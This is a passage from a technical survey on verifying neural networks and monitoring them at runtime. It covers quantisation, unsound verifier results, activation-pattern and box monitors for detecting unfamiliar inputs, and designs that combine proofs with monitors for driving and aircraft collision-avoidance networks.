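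Quantisation changes the network instead. It restricts the weights and the values passed between layers to multiples of fixed steps. If the values are multiples of s0 and the weights are multiples of s1, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s0·s1. Suppose that no implementation's error exceeds E. Jia and Rinard observe that if

s0·s1 > 2E,

rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition.

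Three digits are enough for exact arithmetic on the running network if the inputs are restricted to hundredths. All the weights are 1 or −1, so every sum is a whole number of hundredths and at most 4 in size. But the proof must then be about the quantised network, which can return a different result from the original. For the input 0.504, the original network returns "high", but the quantised network rounds the input to 0.50, computes y = 1 and does not return "high". In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered robust training and verification of quantised networks relatively underexplored, although sound and complete verifiers existed for binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

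Re-running a counterexample on the deployed network takes little computation, but the rules for judging the result must be chosen carefully. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one had proved a property and the other had "refuted" it. In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted input in one fixed software environment and required it to lie exactly within the input region. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers gave the tool its points but did not penalise tools that had reported a proof.

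### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult queries. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool found a counterexample. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

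Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe this case and introduce a test set with known answers. It contains 26 small networks and 206 false robustness claims. For each claim there is a counterexample that standard search methods failed to find, so any reported proof is wrong. They ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

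| Type of network | False claims | Tools that "proved" some of them |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, without pooling | 137 | none |
| ReLU, with average pooling | 20 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT |
| Tanh | 18 | Marabou (2023 version) |
| Sigmoid | 11 | none |
| Vision transformer | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) |

The errors with average pooling came from a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. The library treated every pooling window as moving by exactly its own width. This mistake invalidated the proofs, even though average pooling is linear and so easier to bound than a ReLU. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared this code, they could both give the same wrong answer, so agreement between verifiers is only good evidence if they were developed independently. The exact cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown.

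No tool gave a false proof for the 137 claims about ReLU networks without pooling, but this test would not detect small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of these networks. The bugs caused false proofs only once they shrank the tools' bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network, or made the tools skip 38% to 45% of the new subproblems at each step. Rounding errors are usually far smaller.

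Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools in the main track of the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed at least once to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, one. Agate's developer attributes some of its cases to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

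These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, and a false proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the totals don't show how often the tools gave false proofs. Proof certificates would catch many more errors, but a certificate for the network in real arithmetic does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

### What a check during operation could notice

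A runtime check of y ≤ 2.5 uses the number the machine actually computed, so it detects an output above the limit even if rounding or a bug in the verifier invalidated the proof. It can't detect the underlying error before such an output occurs.

For a robustness claim, the program could warn when the two highest scores differ by less than the expected rounding error, though this would cause some false alarms. Engineers can also run images with known labels through the network on the final hardware. This would reveal a drop in accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%, but only if the test used the same precision and batch size as the deployed system.

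A badly chosen property is a different problem, because a network can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. One property in the 2026 competition requires that at least one of an object detector's predicted boxes still identify an object with enough confidence when the image changes slightly. A detector can satisfy this property while also reporting ten objects that aren't there.

Another set of queries concerns a classifier that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each input region is a box around the numerical representations of one sentence and its automatically generated variants. If someone asks the same question in words whose representation lies outside every box, no proof applies.

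Rechecking the same property during operation can't reveal that it was the wrong property. Detecting that requires other information, such as a second sensor's reading or a record of how the network responded to its training data.

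## Two monitors built from training data: activation patterns and boxes

The 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues records which ReLUs in a late layer are active on the training data. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of each unit's values instead. Both monitors are based on the assumption that a late layer responds similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes.

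### Recording activation patterns

The pattern monitor keeps a separate record for each class. The record starts with the activation patterns of all correctly classified training images in that class. Each pattern is a row of bits, with 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. In operation, the monitor checks whether the new input's pattern is in the record for the class the network chose.

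An exact lookup would warn too often, because a new image of a familiar digit may produce a pattern that differs from every recorded one in a bit or two. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. Cheng and colleagues call the enlarged set the γ-comfort zone of the class.

Suppose that the training data for one class of the running network consist of three inputs:

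| Training input | h1 | h2 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 11 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11 |

The record contains only the pattern 11. The input (−0.2, 0.9) gives a = 0.7 and b = −1.1, so its pattern is 10 and the monitor warns. The input (1, 0) gives a = b = 1, so its pattern is 11 and the monitor accepts it, along with every other input in the right triangle. With γ = 1, the monitor also accepts the patterns 10 and 01, so (−0.2, 0.9) no longer causes a warning. With γ = 2, it accepts all four patterns and never warns.

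In a larger layer, the comfort zone soon becomes too big to store as a list. With 40 ReLUs, there are 821 patterns within distance 2 of any pattern: the pattern itself, 40 that differ in one bit and 780 that differ in two. Cheng and colleagues store the set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that branches on one bit at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Branches that continue identically share nodes, which keeps the graph small if the set is regular. A lookup follows one path, so it takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

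A BDD also makes it easy to raise γ by one. A standard operation makes a single bit irrelevant, and the enlarged set is the union of the results for each bit position. For the set {001}, the results are −01, 0−1 and 00−, where the dash stands for either value. Their union contains 001 and its three neighbours, 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of BDDs at around 200 neurons. In larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question, so the other neurons can take any value without causing a warning. They measure each neuron's effect by the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output. If the monitored layer comes directly before the output layer, this derivative is the connecting weight.

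A monitor could also record more detail by giving each neuron several bits, with one combination for each range of values. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. For example, if 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four ranges from low to high, moving from the second range to the third flips two bits, but moving from the first to the third flips only one.

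### How many errors the pattern monitor catches

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a digit classifier that gets 1.19% of its validation images wrong, watching a layer of 40 ReLUs. With γ = 2, the monitor flags 0.6% of the images, and 31.66% of those are misclassified. With γ = 0, it flags 7.66%, of which 10.70% are misclassified. Per 10,000 images, the results are:

| γ | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of the 119 errors caught |
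|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

A warning at γ = 2 is informative, since a flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But 100 of the 119 errors pass without a warning. Lowering γ to 0 catches most of the errors at the price of 684 false alarms. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds, compared with one every 24 seconds at γ = 2. (Consecutive frames look alike, so in practice the false alarms would probably come in bursts.)

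The 60,000 training images produce at most 60,000 patterns, so with γ = 2 the comfort zones contain at most 49 million of the 2^40 possible patterns, or about 0.005%. They still accept 99.4% of new digits, so the layer's responses to digits are evidently concentrated in a small part of the pattern space. Without this concentration, a record of training patterns would be useless.

The second test used a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic signs and misclassifies 3.27% of its validation images. Cheng and colleagues built the monitor for only one class, the stop sign, and watched 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer.

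| γ | Images flagged | Misclassified among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At γ = 3, more than half of the warnings point to a real error, which looks much better than the result for digits. But the sample seems to be very small, because all eight percentages fit a set of 240 images, with 79 warnings at γ = 0, 8 of them correct, and 11 warnings at γ = 3, 6 of them correct. If so, raising γ removed 66 false alarms and missed only two more errors. That is a good trade-off, but 11 warnings about stop signs are weak evidence about the other 42 classes. The 3.27% error rate covers all the classes, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the stop-sign errors the monitor caught.

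In both tests, the validation images came from the same source as the training images. The results therefore show how well the monitor finds errors on familiar kinds of input, but not how it responds to unfamiliar ones, which are the main reason for having it.

### Boxes around the recorded values

An activation pattern discards the size of each value. The pattern monitor accepted (1, 0) because b = 1 counts the same as b = 0.3. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues stores the smallest and largest value of each unit in the layer, and these intervals form a box. For the three training inputs above, the box is h1 in [0.7, 1.1] and h2 in [0.3, 0.5].

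| Input | h1 | h2 | Pattern monitor (γ = 0) | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.4) | 1.1 | 0.3 | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | accepts | warns |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0 | warns | warns |

The box monitor accepts the inputs in a tilted rectangle whose corners are the three training inputs and (0.7, 0.4). The rectangle covers 1% of the input square, while the pattern monitor accepts 25% of the square.

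A box monitor can also accept an input that a pattern monitor flags. Suppose the training inputs are (0.2, 0.8), which gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and (0.2, −0.8), which gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. The box around these activations is [0, 1] for both units. The input (0.4, 0) gives 0.4 for both units, which is inside the box, but the pattern monitor would warn because neither training input activated both ReLUs.

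Henzinger and colleagues reduce such empty space by clustering. They sort the recorded responses of each class into groups of nearby points and draw a separate box around each group. The monitor accepts an input if its response lies in any box of the predicted class. They add groups until one more would improve compactness by less than a threshold τ. With two groups, each training input in the last example gets its own box, and the monitor warns at (0.4, 0).

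A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so even with clusters, boxes built from its outputs can't distinguish slightly negative inputs from very negative ones. For example, adding (0.4, 0.5), where b = −0.1 and h2 = 0, to the three original training inputs gives a single box with h2 in [0, 0.5]. This box accepts (−0.2, 0.9), where b is −1.1 but h2 is also 0. The pattern monitor accepts this input too, since 10 is now a recorded pattern. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in fully connected layers by recording the sums before the ReLU. The interval for b is then [−0.1, 0.5], and −1.1 lies well outside it.

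Boxes need little memory, only two numbers per unit, and they work with any type of unit. Henzinger and colleagues could not build the pattern monitor's BDD for the traffic-sign network's layer of 84 neurons on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For digits, their box monitor took longer to build than the pattern monitor but was much faster to use, while watching four layers instead of one. They report 159 seconds for clustering, 8 seconds for the rest of the build, and 2 seconds to check 10,000 test images, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image. The pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images.

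### How well boxes detect unfamiliar inputs

Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor on networks trained on only some of the classes in a dataset, using the remaining classes as novel inputs. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 must misclassify a 7, so the monitor should warn. They ran these tests on datasets of digits, clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs.

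They plot the detection and false-alarm rates as bar charts without stating the numbers, but they describe the main comparisons:

- A common alternative is to reject an input when the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. This did poorly when the network knew only a few classes, because it often gave novel inputs a probability close to 1.
- Watching several layers and accepting an input only if all of them accept it produced more warnings, most of the additional ones correct. For digits, the last hidden layer was enough when the network knew many classes, but with few known classes the combination did better than any single layer.
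- In a test with five known digits, extending the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms, though larger boxes also let more novelties through.

They also tried adding the test images of the known classes to the record. This eliminated the false alarms, as it had to, because the monitor accepts every correctly classified input in its record and they counted false alarms on the same test images. The detection rate often barely changed, which is more interesting because the additional images could have stretched the boxes so far that many novelties fitted inside.

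An "octagon" is more precise than a box because it also bounds the sum and difference of each pair of units. In the running example, h1 − h2 never exceeds 0.6 on the three training inputs, so an octagon would exclude the input (0.7, 0.4), where h1 − h2 is 0.8. On digits, however, boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

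How finely to cluster is a matter of judgement, but *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) offers a measure to guide it. Wu and colleagues divide the single large box around all the points into a grid of equal cells and calculate the coverage, which is the fraction of cells that the cluster boxes touch. In their example with five points in a plane, two cluster boxes touch 7 cells of a 5 × 5 grid, so the coverage is 0.28. A monitor that used the single large box would also accept inputs in the rest of the grid, where there are no data points. Wu and colleagues use the coverage to choose τ separately for each class and layer.

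The monitor also has boxes around the responses to misclassified training images. If a new response lies in both a box for correct classifications and a box for misclassifications, the verdict is "uncertain". The monitor rejects any response outside all the boxes for correct classifications, so the additional boxes can only turn acceptances into "uncertain". Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate correct from incorrect cases well.

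Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors for a digit classifier on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised very few false alarms, but those with coarse boxes missed many of the clothing images. Smaller clusters reduced the misses, though in the extreme each box surrounds a single training image and the monitor no longer generalises. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier but usually the fourth from last for a clothing classifier, and they found no rule for predicting which layer is best.

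### Tests by other groups

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a box monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard for how closely the predicted outline must match the runway.

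They compared the box monitor with two simpler checks. One uses the aircraft's position and attitude to test whether it is within the range of approaches for which the network was designed. The other tests whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range for the training images. All figures except the last column are percentages of all test images:

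| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, and the two simple checks do hardly better. Images rejected by the box monitor are nearly twice as likely as average to be errors, but this monitor catches only a fifth of the errors. Using all three monitors catches about half of the errors but rejects 41% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

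The box monitor did much worse on images with heavy artificial noise. The network was wrong on 81.6% of these images. The monitor caught errors on 4.7% of the images and raised false alarms on another 8.5%. The network was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, a lower error rate than on the noisy images overall. The monitor probably did worse because it checks the values behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when noise keeps the network from reporting any. The check of image properties rejected all of the noisy images, including those the network handled correctly.

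The performance of other types of monitor also depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a digit classifier by their AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random unfamiliar input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. GradNorm, the best monitor on images with added noise, reached 0.89 on those images but 0 on images with inverted colours, which means that it gave them all less suspicious scores than ordinary digits. No monitor did best on every kind of input.

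That comparison leaves out the box monitor, which only accepts or rejects inputs and so gives no score to rank them by. Yahiaoui and colleagues add a score by counting the values that lie outside the nearest box, or by summing how far outside they lie. With the box built from the three original training inputs, using intervals on a and b, the inputs (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.9) both violate only the interval for b, so each has a count of 1. Their distances are 0.5 and 1.4, so the second input is more unusual by this measure. For fully connected networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues also combine activation patterns with boxes by clustering the training data by pattern before drawing the boxes.

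In their own tests on two image classifiers, the effect of monitoring more layers depended on how unfamiliar the images were. For a classifier with ten classes, adding four earlier layers to the last hidden one raised the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.955 on images very different from the training data, such as digits and textures. For a classifier with a hundred classes, the same change lowered it from 0.796 to 0.762 on images that resembled the training data. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which don't help to tell a new kind of object from a known one if both appear in similar photographs.

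These AUROC values can't be compared directly with the error rates for digits or runways. A network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly, and a warning that correctly flags the input is then a false alarm about the output. The network may also misclassify an ordinary image. For a machine that acts on the output, the share of errors caught is more relevant, and the measured shares are modest.

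### Monitoring where no proof is available

Azeem and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that verification is infeasible for networks of practical size and doesn't cover unexpected inputs. A robustness proof may show that rain or noise can't change how a network classifies a known traffic sign, but it doesn't cover a billboard with an elephant on it. A monitor can at least compare the network's response to the elephant with its responses to traffic signs, even if nobody anticipated such an input.

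Faster verifiers weaken the argument about size, but they don't help with unfamiliar images such as the elephant. Proving anything about these images requires specifying what the network should do with them, and no output is correct if the classifier lacks an "unknown" class.

Cheng and colleagues' strongest objection to Reluplex and Planet is that an expert must supply the property to be verified. Even a robustness check requires someone to choose a labelled image and a distance. The monitor instead derives its condition from the training data, but engineers must still choose the layer, the neurons and γ, and these choices determine what the monitor accepts. The resulting condition is also hard to assess. An expert can judge whether an aircraft should turn when an intruder approaches from the left, but not whether a network should be allowed to produce a certain row of 40 bits. Dario and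 colleagues likewise consider rules about neuron values uninformative for system safety.

The objection that verifiers handle only piecewise-linear networks is out of date, since later verifiers also accept other activation functions. The pattern monitor has a milder restriction, to ReLUs, which the box monitor does not share.

The monitor works on networks of any size, but it can track only a limited number of neurons in the monitored layer. Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in one network and 21 in the traffic-sign network, and Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to monitor 84. If an unusual input changes only the 63 unmonitored neurons in the traffic-sign layer, the monitor will not detect it.

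The system must also respond usefully to a warning. Wu and colleagues leave open how a system should react to abnormal inputs. Cheng and colleagues suggest passing the warning to the part of the vehicle that combines sensor data, which could then give less weight to the network's output. That response may come too late for a controller that might reach a state with no safe command left.

They also suggest using the rate of warnings to tell developers when operating conditions have drifted away from the training data. This seems more promising than catching individual errors. Even if a monitor misses five errors out of six, a rise in warnings from 0.6% of images to 5% can still indicate drift, and no one has to respond within a fraction of a second.

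### Two meanings of "sound"

Cheng and colleagues call their record of patterns a sound over-approximation of what the training data produced. The word has the same origin as in verification, a set that is certain to contain everything it should, but the guarantees differ:

| | Sound verifier | Sound monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that carries the guarantee | "proved" | a warning |
| What that answer establishes | Every input in the region satisfies the property | The stored set lacks this pattern |
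| What it leaves open | Inputs outside the region | Whether the output is wrong |

A warning at distance γ proves that the new pattern differs in more than γ bits from every pattern recorded for the predicted class, but it does not prove that the prediction is wrong. At γ = 2, the monitor gives 60 warnings per 10,000 digits, of which 41 are false alarms. The absence of a warning does not prove that the output is right either, since 100 errors go undetected.

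Soundness in this sense is also easy to achieve. On the running network with γ = 2, the monitor accepts every pattern, so it never gives a warning, which makes it sound but useless. At the other extreme, a monitor that accepts only the exact training images is sound too.

This weakens the argument that such a guarantee makes certification easier. Cheng and colleagues point out that real-world data are likely to deviate from any test set, which undermines statistical claims about other detectors. Their guarantee still holds when the data deviate because it concerns only the stored patterns. But a certifier would also need to know what share of errors the monitor catches, and that is a statistical claim with the same weakness.

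Henzinger and colleagues state a stronger guarantee for the case where no further input of a known class could enlarge the boxes. Every warning then means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. A finite set of training data can't establish this condition. Even the basic guarantee, that the monitor accepts its own correctly classified training inputs, holds only if the deployed network computes exactly the same values as the network used to build the boxes. Every face of a tight box touches a recorded value, so if the deployed hardware computes h1 = 0.6999 instead of 0.7 for the training input (0.5, 0.2), the monitor warns. Enlarging the boxes slightly prevents this.

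Acceptance by the box monitor does guarantee that the values the monitored layer passes on lie within the stored intervals. In the running example, h1 is at most 1.1 and h2 is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.6 for every accepted input. In a real network, many more units may lie between the monitored layer and the output, and a verifier is needed to work out what the intervals imply.

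## Three systems that combine proofs with monitors

Three designs published between 2019 and 2021 combine proofs with monitors. In one, a verifier's bounds improve the monitor by determining which inputs it accepts. In another, the proof covers only the values that the monitor accepts, so the monitor checks the proof's assumptions. The third proves that a network agrees with an older lookup table, and uses the table wherever the proof fails. The designs also differ in what the machine can do after a warning.

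### Building the monitor from verified bounds

A tight box gives false alarms when an input differs only slightly from the training data. The three training inputs of the running network gave the box h1 in [0.7, 1.1] and h2 in [0.3, 0.5]. If a sensor reads (0.5, 0.25) instead of the training input (0.5, 0.2), h2 falls to 0.25, below the box's lower bound of 0.3, and the monitor warns although nothing unusual has happened.

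Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where even tiny changes in the light could matter. Adding validation data to the record did not solve it. He therefore uses a verifier's method to compute, for each training input, lower and upper bounds on each monitored unit's value that hold as long as no component of the input changes by more than Δ. The monitor stores these bounds instead of the single values.

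With Δ = 0.1, the sums a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 can each change by up to 0.2:

| Training input | Bounds on h1 | Bounds on h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| (0.6, 0.1) | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| (0.8, 0.3) | [0.9, 1.3] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| Box around all three | [0.5, 1.3] | [0.1, 0.7] |

The enlarged box accepts (0.5, 0.25). In general, Cheng proves that if the monitor warns about an input x, then no training input t satisfies

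|x_j − t_j| ≤ Δ for every component j.

An input this close to the training data can therefore never cause a warning. However, the box can also accept inputs that are farther away. For example, the input (0.3, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.1, which the box accepts, although the input is 0.2 away from the nearest training input.

Cheng also allows the disturbance to start at a later layer, with Δ limiting the change in that layer's values. This suits a change in lighting, which alters every pixel but may hardly alter the features the network computes from them. The bounds also pass through fewer layers, so they stay tighter.

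Loose bounds make proofs fail in verification, whereas in a monitor they enlarge the accepted set. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor misses more unusual inputs. Cheng's implementation uses interval arithmetic, which in a deep network could enlarge the set so much that the monitor almost never warns. He mentions more precise alternatives.

The same construction works for activation patterns. A bit is 1 if the lower bound is positive, 0 if the upper bound is zero or less, and free otherwise. With Δ = 0.2, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives b between −0.1 and 0.7, so its second bit is free. All the other bits remain 1, so the monitor accepts the patterns 11 and 10. With γ = 1, the 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues would also accept 01, which no disturbance of this size can produce. Its Hamming distance allows any one bit to differ, whereas verified bounds free only the bits that a small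 disturbance might flip.

This also helps when a monitor uses two bits to record which of four ranges a value falls in, where Hamming distance is a poor measure. If a unit's bounds span two neighbouring ranges, Cheng's monitor stores both codes.

In the race-track test, a network placed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of the images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. At ten frames a second, the robust monitor would give a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Both monitors detected situations missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, at roughly the same rate.

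This result is hard to judge. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and doesn't report the detection rates, the number of images or the value of Δ. Both percentages fit a set of 800 images with five false alarms before the change and one after, though they would fit larger sets too. If the test set was that small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain, although a robust monitor can't raise more false alarms than an ordinary monitor of the same layer, because it accepts everything the ordinary one accepts. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned.

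Cheng suggests that the vehicle switch off some functions or drive more cautiously after a warning. That is a reasonable response to ice on the track, but a car that slowed down for no reason every 80 seconds would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger to the traffic behind it.

### Proofs that hold while the monitor is silent

For any input that the plain box monitor accepts, including inputs nobody anticipated, y = h1 + h2 provably lies in [1.0, 1.6]. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes h1 and h2, so it would be just as short if these units came after fifty layers of image processing.

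Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, use this idea to verify networks that turn a camera image directly into driving instructions, such as the next waypoint. One of their example properties is that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a constraint on pixels, and the whole network is far too large for an exact verifier. Their method avoids both problems by starting from a layer close to the output:

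1. Label a set of images by whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the values in the chosen layer.
3. Run the training images through the network and record a set S that contains all the values they produce in that layer.
4. Let a verifier search S for values at which the classifier reports a right bend and the network's output steers strongly to the left.
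5. In operation, check that the layer's values stay in S.

Write f(x) for the layer's values on image x, g for the rest of the network, and c for the small classifier. If the search in step 4 finds nothing, then for every image x,

f(x) ∈ S and c(f(x)) = 1 ⇒ g(f(x)) does not steer strongly to the left.

The verifier does not analyze f, so only the last layers have to be piecewise linear. Cheng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming for the search, but Reluplex and Planet can also do it.

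They could also have computed a set that provably contains the layer's values for all possible images. But if every pixel may take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without any texture. A set recorded from training images excludes such cases, but it may also exclude a real image that the car will encounter, so the argument needs the monitor.

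#### How precise the recorded set has to be

A plain box was often too coarse for a useful proof, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units in the layer. Suppose the example network had a second output, h1 − h2. The plain box allows values between 0.2 and 0.8, but the difference is never more than 0.6 on the three training inputs. If the monitor also checks the difference, the verifier can prove that this output stays below 0.7. A layer of 100 units has 99 differences between neighbours, compared with 4,950 between all pairs.

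Cheng writes in 2020 that his robust monitors are easy to integrate into this kind of verification. On the running network, however, fewer false alarms come at the price of a weaker proof:

| Δ | h1 | h2 | Proved range of y | Share of the input square accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.7, 1.1] | [0.3, 0.5] | [1.0, 1.6] | 1% |
| 0.1 | [0.5, 1.3] | [0.1, 0.7] | [0.6, 2.0] | 6% |
| 0.2 | [0.3, 1.5] | [0, 0.9] | [0.3, 2.4] | 29% |

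The property y ≤ 1.7 follows from the plain box but not from the box for Δ = 0.1. For Δ = 0.2, the upper bound of 2.4 is worse than the bound of 2 that holds on the entire square, so the monitor no longer contributes anything to it. (The accepted share rises so steeply because h2 = 0 covers every negative value of b.)

Some of this loss comes from the shape of the box, not from Δ. All inputs within 0.1 of a training input have x1 between 0.4 and 0.9, so their output is between 0.8 and 1.8. A monitor that also recorded the sum h1 + h2 would recover this range.

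#### The highway network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network developed by Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. The training data came from one segment of Germany's A9 motorway and covered different weather and lanes. They proved that, as long as the monitored values stay in the recorded set, the network never produces output that would steer the car far left when the road bends right.

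They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and they suspect that the network is at fault rather than the verifier. This property is more useful than one that rules out sharp turns the wrong way, because such turns are a much cruder error and a car that drives straight on in a bend still leaves its lane.

For some properties, the method fails before the proof stage. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier for traffic in the adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the late layers having discarded information that the network doesn't need for its output. An earlier layer might still contain this information, but using it would give the verifier more layers to analyse.

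The small classifier is the weakest part of the argument, because the proof does not cover images of right bends that the classifier fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues therefore make only a statistical claim when the classifier is imperfect. If p is the probability that an image shows a right bend that the classifier misses, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − p. They also require the network to behave safely on the training images that the classifier gets wrong.

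Suppose that 20% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses 5% of these. Then p is 1%, so at ten frames a second there is an uncovered image every ten seconds on average. The monitor gives no warning about such an image if the image's values are in S. Because p has to be estimated from data, the claim is reliable only to the extent that those data match the roads on which the car drives.

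A warning from this monitor means that the proof does not apply to the current image, though the output may still be right. Cheng and colleagues do not specify how the car should react, but they describe the Audi network as a hot standby, a second system that runs alongside the main one. While the main system works, the car can disregard the standby after a warning. If the main system has already failed, the car has no verified source of waypoints after a warning and needs another safe response, such as slowing to a stop.

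### Falling back on the original collision-avoidance tables

The aircraft networks have an advantage over networks that interpret road images, because the lookup tables they replace already contain the right advice. For this reason, Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation for certification. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the tables as both the specification and a backup.

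They divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the tables. For a box B, let N(B) be all the advice that the network gives anywhere in B, and T(B) the advice that the tables allow there. The property to prove is

N(B) ⊆ T(B).

If the tables give different advice at different corners of a box, the network may give any of it. The running network can illustrate this if it answers "high" for y > 1 and "low" otherwise. With x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, three cases are possible:

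| Range of x1 | Network's answers | Table's answers at the corners | Used in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | high | high | network |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | low and high | low and high | network |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | low and high | high | table |

In flight, a conventional program determines which box contains the current situation. If the proof succeeded for that box, the network gives the advice. Otherwise the advice comes from a stored extract of the tables, which Damour and colleagues call the safety net. Both the program and the extract are ordinary software, so existing certification standards cover them.

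Damour and colleagues also trained and evaluated their networks on the same complete set of table entries. They could do this because the tables are the specification, so the networks should memorise them. Normally, evaluating a network on its training data would be a mistake because it rewards memorisation.

#### How many boxes the proofs cover

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they regard as the worst case most of the time. This left the distance and two angles, and they divided that space into 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, on all the boxes, and then used Reluplex and Planet on those it could not settle. For the networks from the Reluplex paper, DeepPoly took 14 minutes and the exact verifiers took another 63 hours.

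Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, gives later results, including some for variable speeds, where there are about 36.8 million boxes:

| Network | Fixed speeds: proved | Time | Variable speeds: proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Reluplex paper | 84% | 5 days | – | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The last two networks were trained differently from the first, which affected proof time far more than the share of boxes proved. The deellip network's coverage was about two percentage points lower than the adversarial one's, but its proofs for fixed speeds finished about 40 times as fast.

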